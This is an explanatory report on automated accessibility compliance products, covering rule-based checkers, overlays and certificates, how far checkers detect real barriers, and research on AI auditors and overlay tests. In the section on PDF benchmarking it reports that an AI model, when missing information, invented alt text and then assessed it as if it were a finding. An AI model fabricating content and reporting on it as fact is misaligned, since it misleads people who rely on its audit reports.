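# Automated compliance products that pass the checker but fail the person served

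## What are automated compliance products, and whom are they meant to serve?

Automated compliance products are software, often sold with services, that companies buy to meet a legal or contractual standard. Some are sold as a way to make a website accessible to disabled people, others as a way to show that a system keeps card details safe or that a privacy notice is lawful. In July 2023 BloomsyBox, an online florist, subscribed to an accessibility overlay, a third-party script that alters a page in the visitor's browser without changing the site's own code. A blind person who could not use the shop sued it that December, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025).

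The florist bought the overlay to make its shop usable for disabled customers and to protect itself from lawsuits. Vendors tend to sell these as if they were the same thing. UserWay, which supplied the overlay, had advertised full legal compliance "for as little as $49/month" with no change to a site's existing code, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation*. But a website can do well on a test even if some customers cannot use it.

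### Products that check, repair and certify

An automated checker is software that tests a page, system or document against fixed rules and reports passes and failures. WAVE, developed at Utah State University, and accessScan, from the overlay vendor accessiBe, both test web pages. A checker does not change the page. accessiBe's *Accessibility is the right thing to do, Compliance is legally required* describes accessScan as "an auditing tool, not a remediation one". A developer or another product can act on its findings.

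A remediation product is software sold to remove the failures a checker reports, or to make an organisation compliant outright. Overlays belong here. Perkins Access' *Do accessibility overlays work?* separates toolbars, with which visitors adjust text size or contrast for themselves, from scripts that look for faults such as unlabelled buttons and patch them while the page loads. Many overlays combine the two. accessiBe used to advertise that the menu in its overlay, accessWidget, covered about 30% of the accessibility standard's requirements and that an AI process dealt with the other 70% within 48 hours. The automatic part involves a good deal of inference: as AFB's *Accessibility Overlays* (2022) explains, the script guesses what each element is and injects the code it takes to be missing. (AFB is the American Foundation for the Blind. Both it and Perkins sell accessibility consulting,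 so they compete with the products they criticise.)

Certifying products give the buyer a document, which may be a public accessibility statement, a signed certificate, or a VPAT (the standard form on which a supplier records how far a product meets accessibility criteria). EqualWeb, another overlay vendor, offers a pack containing a certificate signed by an accredited specialist, a scan history, and a record of what the company repaired.

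The same firm often sells all of these. accessiBe's home page offered a free audit, the overlay and a "Compliant Accessibility statement and certifications" together, according to a copy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, filed as an exhibit. Customers receive the statement after they install the overlay, and accessiBe's *Does accessWidget mitigate legal risk?* says the statement "certifies" conformance with the standard. If someone threatens to sue, accessiBe supplies screenshots of two test results as proof that the site is accessible, one from WAVE, which an outside body produces, and one from accessiBe's own accessScan. It also supplies an annotated screenshot meant to show what the site "looks like for a blind user with a screen reader". UserWay's *Build Your Accessibility Plan* lists monitoring, VPATs and litigation support beside its overlay,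 along with optional manual audits for problems "that automation can't detect".

### The buyer, the auditor, the challenger and the person served

Buyers usually have a lawsuit in mind. Egan (2026), who advises businesses on such claims, counts over 3,000 website accessibility suits in US federal courts in 2025. accessiBe addresses this worry by telling customers that what matters is whether they can demonstrate "meaningful, ongoing steps". Monthly audit reports help them do so.

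Next comes whoever issues the pass. This can be a piece of software, an independent accountant or, as with accessScan, the vendor itself.

A regulator or a plaintiff may then challenge the result. In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented what its overlay could do. The FTC acted chiefly for the product's buyers, who were to receive refunds from the settlement. An FTC director said that companies looking for help "must be able to trust that products do what they are advertised to do". Disabled plaintiffs sue the buyers directly. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), from Accessibility.com, counts 160 federal filings that month and examines 92 of them closely. Repeat plaintiffs brought 97% of those 92, and a single law firm filed 34%, which helps explain why some businesses see the suits as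 a tax rather than a sign that customers have trouble using their sites. Yet 96% of the 92 alleged that the site did not work with a screen reader, and 90% asked the court to order repairs.

The person served is the person the rule protects, here the disabled customer. That person rarely chooses the product or complains to whoever did. *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from WebAIM, the accessibility group behind WAVE, reports on 1,539 responses collected in December 2023 and January 2024. About two thirds of respondents said they contacted website owners about barriers "not very often" or never. A buyer can therefore receive a clean report every month without hearing from the customers who gave up on the site.

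### How a screen reader user moves through a page

A screen reader speaks a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It works from the page's code, not its appearance. A line of large bold type looks like a heading to a sighted visitor, but a screen reader treats it as one only if the developer marked it as a heading.

Marking headings matters because few people listen to a long page from the top. When WebAIM asked respondents what they would do first to find something on a lengthy page, 71.6% said they would move through the headings. Another 13.6% would use the Find feature, 6.4% would read the page through and 4.8% would go by its links. One participant in HeydonWorks' *Responses To The Screen Reader Strategy Survey* described pressing 1 or 2 to jump to a heading of that level, or H to jump to any heading. If the page has no headings, the participant starts at the top and pages down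 past the navigation links.

A screen reader can also gather every link on a page into a list, as State Center Community College District's *How Do Students with Screen Readers Navigate?* describes. The list helps only if each link makes sense without the sentence around it, so twenty entries that all read "click here" are useless. In a form, the user moves from field to field and hears the label that the code attaches to each one. The FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe describes a mortgage calculator, on a site running accessWidget, that displayed a down payment of 20% while the screen reader said "text".

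WebAIM's respondents also ranked what troubles them most. Missing or improper image descriptions came sixth and missing or improper headings eighth. Respondents placed both below CAPTCHAs (puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human), menus and dialogs that do not behave as expected, links or buttons that make no sense, and screens that change without warning. Many of these problems concern how a page behaves in use, which is harder to test by rule than whether a tag is present. The ranking is only a guide, because WebAIM did not control its sample and one respondent in ten used a screen reader for reasons other than a disability.

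### What WCAG requires

Most of these products are based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international standards body. Version 2.2 appeared in October 2023 and has 13 guidelines, according to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*. Each guideline has success criteria, the testable requirements that determine whether a page conforms.

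Each criterion has one of three levels. Level A covers the most basic requirements, AA adds a fuller set, and AAA adds the most demanding ones. A site reaches AA only if it satisfies every applicable criterion at both A and AA. The FTC notes in its complaint that US rules for federal agencies and for state and local government require AA. AA is also the level vendors usually promise. W3C advises against requiring AAA for entire sites because some content cannot meet it.

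Software can test success criterion 3.1.1 (Level A) well. The criterion requires a page's code to identify the language of the text so that a screen reader loads the right pronunciation rules, as W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.1 Language of Page (Level A)* explains. The UK Government Digital Service's *3.1.1 Language of Page (A)* gives three examples of failure: no language declared, the word "English" where the valid code is "en", and a Spanish greeting on a page declared as English. A program can catch a missing or invalid code with certainty, and it can usually catch a mismatch by comparing the declared language with the text.

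Criterion 1.1.1, also at Level A, needs judgement. Every image or other non-text item must have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". For an image this is normally alt text, a written description that a screen reader reads aloud. Software can easily check that alt text exists, but whether it serves the purpose depends on why the picture is there. A photograph of a steak calls for the name of the dish on a menu, and perhaps for a note on the lighting in a photographer's portfolio. On a site running accessWidget, the FTC found the alt text "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" on a page whose pictures showed filet mignon and bison. accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement* disputes the allegations in general and reports that the company could not reproduce many of the alleged errors. Still, the example shows how a page can have alt text for every image and misinform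 a diner. Groves, a specialist in automated testing tools, writes in *automated web accessibility testing tools are not judges* that none can tell with complete certainty whether a page passes this criterion.

Many criteria fall between these two. For instance, HTML5 Accessibility's *a tools errand* (2025) points out that a tool can simulate enlarged text but cannot confirm that a person can still read and use the result. Tools can also check more than they once could. A current AI model can look at the steak and reject "brown bread", though it still has to infer what the restaurant meant the picture to convey. The University of Wisconsin–Madison advises its staff that AI-assisted tools show promise on barriers that older checkers could not assess, but do not replace human evaluation.

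### Security and privacy products

Security and privacy compliance involves much the same parties but different documents. A vulnerability scan automatically searches a computer system for known weaknesses, such as outdated software or an unsafe setting. Companies that take card payments use these scans to show that they protect cardholders. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses whether a company's security and related controls are suitably designed and, in the fuller type, whether they worked over a period of time. Business customers often ask for one before they hand over data.

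A privacy notice tells people what personal data an organisation collects, why, and who else receives it. A cookie banner asks visitors whether they accept tracking. A consent management platform records the visitor's choice and passes it to other companies.

The person served may be a cardholder, someone whose records a supplier stores on its server, or a visitor who clicked "reject". None of them would normally see the scan or the SOC 2 report. The visitor sees the banner but cannot easily tell whether tracking stopped after the click.

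### When the score improves and the person is no better off

The failure at issue occurs when a company adopts a product and the measured result improves, but the result for the person served stays the same or gets worse.

Suppose a clothing shop's website has forty photographs without alt text, and a checker reports forty failures. A script then copies each photograph's file name into its alt text. If the checker tests only whether alt text exists, it now reports no failures, but a blind customer hears forty strings of letters and digits and is no better able to choose a sweater. The FTC reported this kind of alt text for a sweater on one site running accessWidget. Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

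A page can pass a checker and still fail a disabled person for two reasons. First, a checker tests only part of WCAG, so a page that passes may not meet the standard. Second, WCAG does not cover every barrier (anything that stops a disabled person from completing a task or seriously hinders them), so a page can meet the whole standard and still be difficult or impossible for some people to use. W3C itself publishes supplemental guidance for improving access beyond WCAG.

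Fraud is a separate problem because it involves deception. The FTC alleged that accessiBe paid $1,900 for a favourable article on the site Webdesigner Depot that looked like an independent review. That would have misled buyers even if the overlay had worked perfectly. An honest vendor can also sell a product that raises scores but helps nobody, and may sincerely believe the scores are meaningful.

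A product that fails its own test is a different case. If an overlay promises to label every button and the checker still finds unlabelled ones, the buyer can see the defect and ask for a refund. Part of the FTC's case is of this kind if WCAG is the standard. Manual testing found failures at Levels A and AA, and accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they examined. This is serious evidence against the promise of compliance, but it is not enough to establish that a rising checker score concealed the errors. That would require scores from the same pages before and after installation, which the FTC's account of the errors does not include.

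A product that removes a third of the barriers on a site does not count as failing the people it serves, because it has made them better off, even if its vendor advertises full compliance and deserves a regulator's attention for it. The same product can also help one user of a page and hinder another. A menu that enlarges text may suit a shopper with low vision while the script behind it interferes with another shopper's screen reader. An outcome test, which measures whether people achieve what they came to do, therefore has to report results for those groups separately.

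## How much of what blocks a user can an automated checker detect?

Published estimates of how much a rule-based checker detects range from 14% to 57%. They differ partly because the tools differ, but mostly because the studies count different things. Nearly all of the estimates are based on comparing a checker's results with WCAG or a list of known faults, not with what happens when a disabled person uses the page.

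### How a rule engine works

When a browser loads a page, it turns the code into a tree of elements such as headings, images and form fields, which scripts can then change. An automated checker applies its rules to the resulting tree. For its annual survey of a million home pages, WebAIM (2025) ran the WAVE checker on each page "after scripting and styles were applied", so a script that patches a page as it loads can change the page's results.

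Each rule picks out certain elements and applies a test to them. A bare version of the rule for missing alt text takes three lines of JavaScript:

```js
const images = [...document.querySelectorAll("img")];
const failures = images.filter(img => !img.hasAttribute("alt"));
console.log(failures.length + " images without alt text");
```

Commercial and open-source engines check more carefully but work on the same principle. For example, they skip images that the page hides from everyone and accept other valid ways of naming an image. WAVE reports a count of errors. Lighthouse, Google's page-testing tool, uses the rules of axe-core, a popular open-source engine, and gives some more weight than others, as HTTP Archive (2025) explains. It turns the results into a score out of 100.

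Suppose a restaurant's menu page shows a photograph of filet mignon. Here are five ways to code it:

```html
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg">
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="IMG_4471.jpg">
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Brown bread on a plate">
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="">
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Filet mignon with green beans">
```

The rule above reports only the first line, so it passes three useless descriptions along with the useful one. A stricter rule could catch the second line, because file names follow a pattern. WebAIM looks for such patterns, and in 2025 it found questionable or repetitive text on 13.4% of the images that had alt text. A checker can't detect the error in the third line from the code alone. The fourth is harder still, because an empty description is the correct way to tell a screen reader to skip a decorative picture. A rule that treated every empty description as an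 error would wrongly report thousands of decorative borders and flourishes.

Behaviour is a separate difficulty. This code opens a box in which a customer picks a delivery date:

```html
<div role="dialog" aria-label="Choose a delivery date">
  <button>Monday</button>
  <button>Tuesday</button>
</div>
```

A checker can confirm that a pop-up box has a role and a name. *FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scan of the page at one moment cannot establish whether keyboard focus (the place where the next keystroke takes effect) moves into the box when it opens and returns when it closes. If focus stays behind, a screen reader user may not learn that the box exists. The paper gives the example of the US National Park Service's park finder. When the page loads, a checker can verify the search form's label and the text contrast. It cannot yet test whether a keyboard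 user can get through the list of parks, because the list does not appear until someone searches.

### High scores and common errors

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović built a page that was deliberately as inaccessible as possible and still scored 100 in Lighthouse. It takes very little to do serious damage without touching anything that a markup rule inspects. For instance, one line of script can cancel every keystroke:

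```js
document.addEventListener("keydown", event => event.preventDefault());
```

Someone who cannot use a mouse can no longer tab to any link or button on that page, but every label and tag is still in order. Ordinary mistakes can have similar effects, though nobody would write this line by accident on a shop's website. A talk summarised in Conffab's *A false sense of accessibility* lists form errors, custom controls and notifications among the things a person must check by operating the page, and warns that an unusable page can still get a perfect Lighthouse score.

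In 2025, HTTP Archive reported a median Lighthouse accessibility score of over 85, while WebAIM detected WCAG failures on 94.8% of home pages, with an average of 51 errors per page. The two projects sample the web differently, but their figures are compatible because a page can pass most of Lighthouse's weighted rules and still break several important ones.

The latest results are worse. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* puts the 2026 average at 56.1 errors per home page. The share of pages with a detected failure rose to 95.9%, the same as in 2024, after falling from 97.8% in 2019, according to the yearly figures in Ott, in *This still not for everyone*. About 96% of the errors belong to six types:

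- low-contrast text
- images without alt text
- form fields without labels
- empty links
- empty buttons
- no declared language

A rule can easily identify all six, which makes it feasible to survey a million pages but also means that the survey gives only a minimum count of the barriers users face.

### Why one study finds 14% and another 57%

A checker can miss a real problem (a false negative) or report something that harms nobody (a false positive). Researchers usually measure both kinds of error by having experts examine the same pages by hand.

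Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, did this for six checkers on nine pages from three Australian websites, among them the Prime Minister's and a public transport service. Three experts assessed each page separately, settled their differences by majority and consulted a legally blind expert user. They identified 650 violations of WCAG 2.0 at Levels A and AA. The study then calculated three figures for each tool:

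- **Coverage**, the share of success criteria on which the tool reported anything at all, ranged from 23% to 50%.
- **Completeness**, the share of the 650 violations that it found, ranged from 14% to 38%. Later studies call this recall.
- **Correctness**, the share of its reports that were real violations, reached 96% for the most careful tool. Later studies call this precision.

TAW, the most complete tool, found 38% of the violations, but 29% of its reports were false positives. The two most correct tools found 30% and 28% of the violations. Using the best available combination of tools for each criterion would have raised completeness to 55%. The tools also agreed more on bad sites than on good ones, apparently because bad sites have more of the typical errors that every tool looks for. A checker is less informative on a site whose owner has already fixed those errors.

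In *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), the UK Government Digital Service describes building a page with 143 deliberate failures in 19 categories and running ten checkers on it. The best tool found 37% of the failures if only errors and warnings counted, and another reached 41% if prompts to check something by hand also counted. Google's developer tools found the fewest, at 17%. Together the ten tools found 71%, but they all missed the other 42 failures, such as long passages in italics and links distinguished only by colour.

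Specialists disputed the test's design in the comments below the article. Wilco Fiers, who helped run a W3C group on testing rules, objected that nobody builds pages like this and that tools for developers find less because they avoid false positives. Steve Green thought the results overstated the tools' ability, because most of the serious failures he met in practice came from scripted form controls, date pickers and carousels, and the page had none. Both criticisms seem fair, since the percentage of planted failures a tool detects depends on which failures the testers chose to plant.

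The highest figure comes from Deque, which has an interest in the result because it develops axe-core and sells testing products built on it. Its *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues* draws on more than 2,000 first-time audits, covering over 13,000 pages and nearly 300,000 issues. Axe-core detected 57% of the issues, compared with the 20–30% that people in the field usually quoted. Deque's chief technology officer openly attributed the higher figure to the company's switch from counting how many success criteria a tool could test to counting individual issues.

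The share of problems a checker detects depends on whether we count individual issues, failed criteria, or barriers that stop the user. For example, a shop page might have 50 low-contrast captions and a payment form that nobody can submit by keyboard. A checker that reports every caption but misses the form has found 98% of the issues (50 of 51) and failures of half the criteria the page breaks (one of two), but none of the barriers that stop a purchase. The example exaggerates a real pattern, since low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average home page WebAIM tested in 2025.

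Two other studies measure coverage against different totals. *SoK* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted the problems of websites and mobile apps into 55 types and found that 14 tools together could detect 31 of them. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Fischer and colleagues, which found that widely used checkers together covered only one sixth of WCAG's criteria.

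| Study | What it counted | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, 2025 | WCAG criteria, several tools together | about 17% |
| Vigo and colleagues | WCAG criteria on which one tool reports anything | 23–50% |
| Vigo and colleagues | Violations that experts found on nine pages, one tool | 14–38% |
| Government Digital Service, 2017 | Planted failures, one tool | 17–41% |
| Government Digital Service, 2017 | Planted failures, ten tools together | 71% |
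| Nie and colleagues | Types of issue, 14 tools together | 56% |
| Deque | Individual issues in first-time audits, axe-core | 57% |

Deque's figure is useful to developers who want to know how much of a first clean-up they can organise with a tool. The lower figures are a better guide for a company that wants to know whether a clean report means conformance, because a single undetected failure rules it out. The older results also need some allowance for progress. axe-con's *The State of Accessibility* (2025) announced new axe rules that would cover up to another 10% of issues by volume.

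### From the standard to the user

Even a checker that reported every violation of WCAG would miss many of the problems users encounter. For *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. WCAG 2.0's success criteria covered 50.4% of them. For problems that the criteria did cover, 16.7% of the websites had applied a technique recommended in WCAG, but it had not solved the problem.

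Better software can narrow the gap between the checker and the standard, but not the gap between the standard and the user.

WCAG 2.1 and 2.2 have added criteria since the study, so the share of problems covered might be higher today. The participants were all blind, so the result does not carry over to people with low vision or limited movement. Some of the uncovered problems may also have troubled sighted visitors. A lawyer might call those poor usability rather than inaccessibility, but either kind can make a blind customer abandon an order. Largely for this reason, *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds in its definition of a navigation failure, provided the problem affects a blind or low-vision person's ability to navigate the site.

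A checker that finds 40% of WCAG failures does not necessarily detect 20% of users' problems, even if WCAG covers half of those problems. The 40% is a share of failures in the code, while the half is a share of the problems users meet. One unlabelled search box is a single failure in the code, but it can cause a problem for every blind participant in a study. Low-contrast text, the most common error on the web, causes no problem for someone who listens to the page, though it may be unreadable for someone with low vision. The true figure for blind users could be well above or below 20%, and it will vary from site to site.

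Some barriers that WCAG does not cover are mundane. In a comment on WebAIM's article, an IT worker who builds tools for disabled people complained that cookie pop-ups appear in a different place and form on every site. Each one is a substantial delay for someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer and click, and the commenter had seen audits that dwelt on button spacing and ignored this delay. This is one person's account, but it describes a delay that adds up across many websites, which no test of a single page would detect.

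### What AI auditors add

An AI model can judge whether alt text fits a picture, and it can press keys to find out where focus goes when the delivery box opens. Researchers have recently tested both abilities.

Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, assigned a separate AI agent to each of 40 WCAG criteria. The agents could click, type and take screenshots as they investigated saved copies of 24 pages from scholarly platforms such as online libraries. The researchers used earlier professional audits as the answer key. Those audits had recorded a failure in 78 of the study's 250 pairs of a page and a criterion.

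| Method | Failures found, out of 78 | Reports that matched the audits |
|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 (36%) | 90% |
| AI model given a screenshot and the page structure | 52 (67%) | 61% |
| AI agents operating the page | 67 (86%) | 56% |

The agents' clearest advantage was in detecting keyboard failures. They found nine of ten cases in which a control did not work by keyboard or focus got stuck, while the other two methods found none. They also found six of eight alt text failures, compared with one for axe-core.

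The agents' precision of 56% is low partly because the researchers counted a page as passing a criterion whenever the audit did not mention a failure, and auditors do not list everything. The researchers flagged 27 of the agents' 53 apparent false positives as possible real failures that the audit missed. If all 27 were real, precision would be 78%, but nobody has independently checked them. The results also call for caution because 19 of the 24 pages had appeared in data used while refining the agents. On the other five, the agents found 14 of 15 failures and axe-core found six, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

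Zhong and colleagues had experts label 197 elements from 54 real pages, covering ten criteria that often need manual testing. Their system, InterA11y, gives a model detailed instructions for each criterion and tools for operating the page. It found 79% of the failures, and 93% of its reports were correct. The best earlier AI checker found 44%. InterA11y was nearly perfect on text alternatives and the purpose of links, but it caught only about half of the failures involving keyboard use or feedback such as error messages. The pages were offline copies, so the test could not include anything that needed a login or a live server.

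Earlier AI checkers also proved inconsistent. When Zhong and colleagues ran three of them with four current models on purpose-built test cases, changing the model shifted one checker's share of false reports by as much as 26.5 percentage points. The model that did best in one checker could do worst in another. A company's score could therefore change when its supplier switched models, even if the website had not changed. Better instructions and evidence reduce the problem. With InterA11y, the share of false reports on real pages varied by only two points between models. In Mishra and colleagues' study, two runs of the agents with the same model agreed on 241 of 250 verdicts.

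A model that operates the page can still report many false failures. Fliti and colleagues sent a browser agent through 19 tasks on public websites, and only 41.4% of the failures their system reported were real, even after added checks on the evidence had raised the figure from 23.5%. Ge and colleagues got better results without using a language model during testing. Their program presses keys at random and checks what follows against fixed rules, such as that focus must move into a dialog after it opens. On 31 websites generated to resemble real ones, 274 of its 309 reports (88.7%) were correct, compared with 57.2% for an AI agent. Alt text aside, detecting much of what older checkers miss may depend more on operating the page than on a model's judgement.

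Some PDF checkers fail documents over details that do not affect users. Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, edited 35 research papers into 125 versions whose faults they knew. Two rule-based checkers, PAC 2024 and axesPDF, routinely failed documents because the spaces between words had no tags, which makes no difference to a screen reader. A remediation product that tagged every space would improve the result without helping people who use screen readers. Adobe Acrobat Pro, by contrast, marked reading order and colour contrast as needing a manual check.

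The same study tested five AI models from early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, classified 85% of documents correctly overall and 70% on the quality of alt text. The others scored 40–50% on alt text. Most of the models marked documents without images as failing because alt text was missing. When the researchers withheld information that a model needed, Claude 3.5 invented alt text in 32% of cases and then assessed it. Newer models probably do this less, but the error is worrying in a compliance product because the resulting report reads exactly like a finding about the document.

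### A page with 100 barriers

Suppose a shop's website has 100 barriers, and a checker reports 40 of them with no false alarms. The shop then buys a remediation product that clears 36 of the 40 alerts. The product removes 20 of those 36 barriers, but the other 16 remain in a form that the checker accepts, such as a photograph whose alt text is now its file name. The product's script also adds five barriers that the checker cannot detect, perhaps boxes that open without moving keyboard focus.

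| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 | 4 | −90% |
| Barriers | 100 | 85 | −15% |

The site now has 100 − 20 + 5 = 85 barriers. The checker detected 40% of the barriers before the purchase, but now detects only 4 of 85, less than 5%. A buyer therefore cannot use coverage rates measured on untreated pages, including Deque's 57%, to predict what share of barriers a checker would find after a product has modified the site.

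The gap would remain even if every repair were genuine. A product that properly fixed all 36 reported barriers and added none would cut barriers by 36%, to 64, while alerts would still fall by 90%. The checker's report would be the same in both cases, so the shop could not use it to tell whether 64 or 85 barriers remained.

The number of barriers also does not show how well customers can use the site. If one of the five new barriers blocks the payment button, a keyboard user who could buy something last week no longer can. If the 20 that disappeared include an unlabelled card number field, a blind customer may be able to pay for the first time, and a 15% reduction understates the product's benefit.

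## What does an accessibility overlay do, and what do tests of it find?

The shop with 100 barriers was a made-up example. Since 2024, three research projects have published tests of real overlays on websites that the researchers built, copied or found online. The overlays fixed some simple faults, mainly missing alt text and unlabelled form fields, but they left many serious faults in place and added some new ones.

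### How the script changes a page

A site owner installs an overlay by pasting a line like this into the site's template:

```html
<script src="overlay.js" async></script>
```

The line makes every visitor's browser fetch and run the vendor's program. The word `async` lets the browser carry on building the page in the meantime, so the overlay usually starts work on a page that is already partly or wholly on screen. The program then goes through the page's elements, much as a checker does, looking for missing information. Take a furniture shop whose product page contains these four:

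```html
<img src="IMG_2093.jpg">
<div class="icon-basket" onclick="addToBasket()"></div>
<span>Card number</span> <input type="text">
<p class="large-bold">Delivery and returns</p>
```

Where a sighted visitor sees a sofa, a screen reader user encounters an image with no description. The code does not identify the basket icon as a button, the text field for the card number has no name, and the heading is coded as an ordinary paragraph.

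The overlay has to guess what each element is for. It can run the photograph through an image-recognition model, treat anything that responds to a click as a button, borrow the nearest text as the name of a field, and take large bold type for a heading. It then writes these guesses into the page:

```html
<img src="IMG_2093.jpg" alt="A sofa in a room">
<div class="icon-basket" onclick="addToBasket()"
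     role="button" tabindex="0" aria-label="Basket"></div>
<span>Card number</span> <input type="text" aria-label="Card number">
<p class="large-bold" role="heading" aria-level="2">Delivery and returns</p>
```

The `role` and `aria-` attributes belong to ARIA, a W3C vocabulary for describing page elements to screen readers and similar software. `tabindex="0"` lets a keyboard user reach the icon with the Tab key. The page looks the same, but a screen reader now announces a heading, a button and a field called "Card number". The field's name is an improvement for a blind customer at the checkout.

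The basket icon is a less successful repair. The overlay took its label from the element's class name, so the customer can't tell whether the button adds the sofa to the basket or opens the basket. An HTML button responds to Enter and the space bar automatically, but this element responds only to a click, and giving it a new role doesn't change that. Unless the overlay also adds code to handle the keys, a customer without a mouse can reach the button, but pressing Enter does nothing. A rule-based checker would probably pass the button either way, because it has a role and a name.

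The University of Minnesota's *6 Reasons to Avoid Using Web Accessibility Overlays* (2022) notes that an overlay leaves the site's own code unchanged. The overlay therefore has to repeat its repairs for each visitor, and they disappear if the visitor's browser blocks the script, the vendor's server fails or the site's owner stops paying. The repairs also take time, and Arizona State University's *Caution About Accessibility Overlays*, written for its staff, warns that they can slow a page unacceptably.

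### The settings menu

In most overlays, a floating button opens a menu of display settings. The menu can often adjust text and contrast and read the page aloud. Some menus offer profiles with names such as "blind" or "visually impaired" that each turn on several settings at once.

An overlay's menu and automatic repairs serve different people. The repairs apply to every visitor and mostly affect what a screen reader announces. The menu mostly affects appearance, and only for visitors who find and open it. A test of one part is therefore weak evidence about the other.

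Browsers and operating systems already offer most of the settings in these menus. Groves compared overlays with these built-in settings in 2021 and early 2022, and found only one overlay that enlarged text beyond 200%. It was much less usable than the browser's own zoom. In some overlays, enlarged text overlapped or vanished. Vendors may have fixed those faults since.

The built-in reading voices have a similar limitation. Carleton University's *Overly Overlaid with Over Promising* timed one on a hospital's website at 264 words a minute on its fastest setting. Many daily screen reader users train themselves to listen at 800 or more, according to the article, so the overlay's voice would cut their speed by about two thirds. The article says the feature could still suit someone who wants a page read aloud while getting dressed.

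A browser setting also applies to every site, whereas a visitor normally has to set up an overlay separately on each site. Some vendors avoid this by applying a visitor's choices to every other site that uses their overlay. Perkins Access considers this a breach of privacy when the visitor has not agreed to it, because the choices may reveal a disability.

### Why automatic repairs go wrong

The most detailed examples come from Daniela Kubesch, an accessibility engineer who studied overlays for a master's thesis. She bought several, installed them on a copy of a German-language music festival's website that she had chosen for its poor accessibility, and recorded what they changed. *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens* (2024) shows a drawing of a human ear surrounded by red sound waves, which an overlay described as "A close-up of a cat's face". It correctly described another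 picture as a group of people in a room, but left out the instruments they were each holding, which are probably why the picture is on the festival's website.

Current image models would be much less likely to mistake the ear for a cat. Headings are harder to infer, because they depend on how the writer meant to organise the page. One overlay changed the structure of the festival's press page as follows:

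| Text on the press page | Original code | With the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the festival | Heading, level 1 | Heading, level 1 |
| "Press" | Heading, level 1 | Heading, level 1 |
| First sentence of the introduction | Ordinary text | Heading, level 4 |
| Section on press releases | Heading, level 2 | Heading, level 3 |
| Section on press images | Heading, level 2 | Heading, level 3 |
| A sentence in bold | Ordinary text | Heading, level 4 |
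| Links to PDF files | Links | Headings, level 4 |
| Text of the cookie banner | Ordinary text | Heading, level 4 |

The original page had four headings that gave a fair outline of its contents. With the overlay on, a screen reader user who pressed H to jump between headings would also land on stray sentences, download links and the cookie banner. This is a serious problem because most screen reader users search long pages by heading. One of Kubesch's participants said, "If I have one thousand headings, it doesn't really help me."

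Sometimes the information an overlay needs is missing from the code. On the festival's news page, each filter had a number in a red circle beside it. Sighted visitors could work out that this was a count of posts, but screen reader users heard the number without an explanation, even with the overlays on. Somebody at the festival could have fixed this by adding the word "posts".

Pages also change after the first scan. When a customer opens a menu or applies a filter, the site's own script may add elements that the overlay has never processed. An overlay can ask the browser to alert it to such changes:

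```js
new MutationObserver(repairPage)
  .observe(document.body, { childList: true, subtree: true });
```

Here `repairPage` stands for the whole scanning and guessing routine, which now runs each time something appears on the page. The repair still comes after the change, so a fast user may reach an element before the overlay has labeled it. If the site's script then redraws that part of the page, it may discard the label, and the overlay has to repair that part again.

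One overlay only partly fixed the festival's main menu. The menu slid in from the right when a visitor pressed a button, but its code came after everything else on the page, so screen reader users had to go to the bottom to find it. The overlay moved keyboard focus into the open menu and kept it there, which is the usual way to handle a pop-up. But it also treated the menu as the kind of pop-up that closes by itself after a few seconds, and screen reader users' focus sometimes jumped elsewhere.

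This was partly a conflict between the overlay and the visitor's screen reader, since an overlay may change the page or take over keys while the screen reader is using them. Disabled people interviewed for *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible*, by the University of Washington research centre UW CREATE, reported that overlays with a "screen reader mode" clashed with their own screen readers. Partly to avoid such conflicts, *From Struggle to Success* (2026) proposes AskEase, an assistant that guides a screen reader user through a task step by step without changing the interface. Its designers intend it for software that is already fairly accessible, so it would not solve the problems of a page like the furniture shop's.

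### Overlays on websites with known errors

Kubesch's examples show how overlays go wrong, but showing that they raise scores without removing the main barriers requires automated and manual results from the same pages. Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025), of Drexel University, collected both in *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*. They built two HTML websites with different layouts and put a range of known accessibility errors into them. They then added three overlays and tested the results automatically and by hand, using a keyboard and a screen reader.

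The overlays improved accessibility according to automated tests, but manual tests found that major errors remained. The overlays did best at supplying alt text and correcting form fields, although Hartman and Gorichanaz observed "substantial drawbacks" even there.

The same researchers published a longer paper in June 2026 with the same design and tests on a variety of devices. It appears to be a fuller account of the same work rather than independent confirmation. *Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026) describes the errors that the overlays corrected as moderate, with simple solutions. Numerous severe errors remained, even on pages that the overlays reported to be "100% compliant", so a shop owner who relied on that message would have had no reason to look for them.

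This pattern arises because an overlay has to detect a fault before it can repair it, so it mostly repairs faults that an outside checker also counts. Those faults also tend to be easier to fix. An overlay can fix missing alt text by inserting one value, but to repair a date picker that traps keyboard focus, it has to rewrite how the picker behaves.

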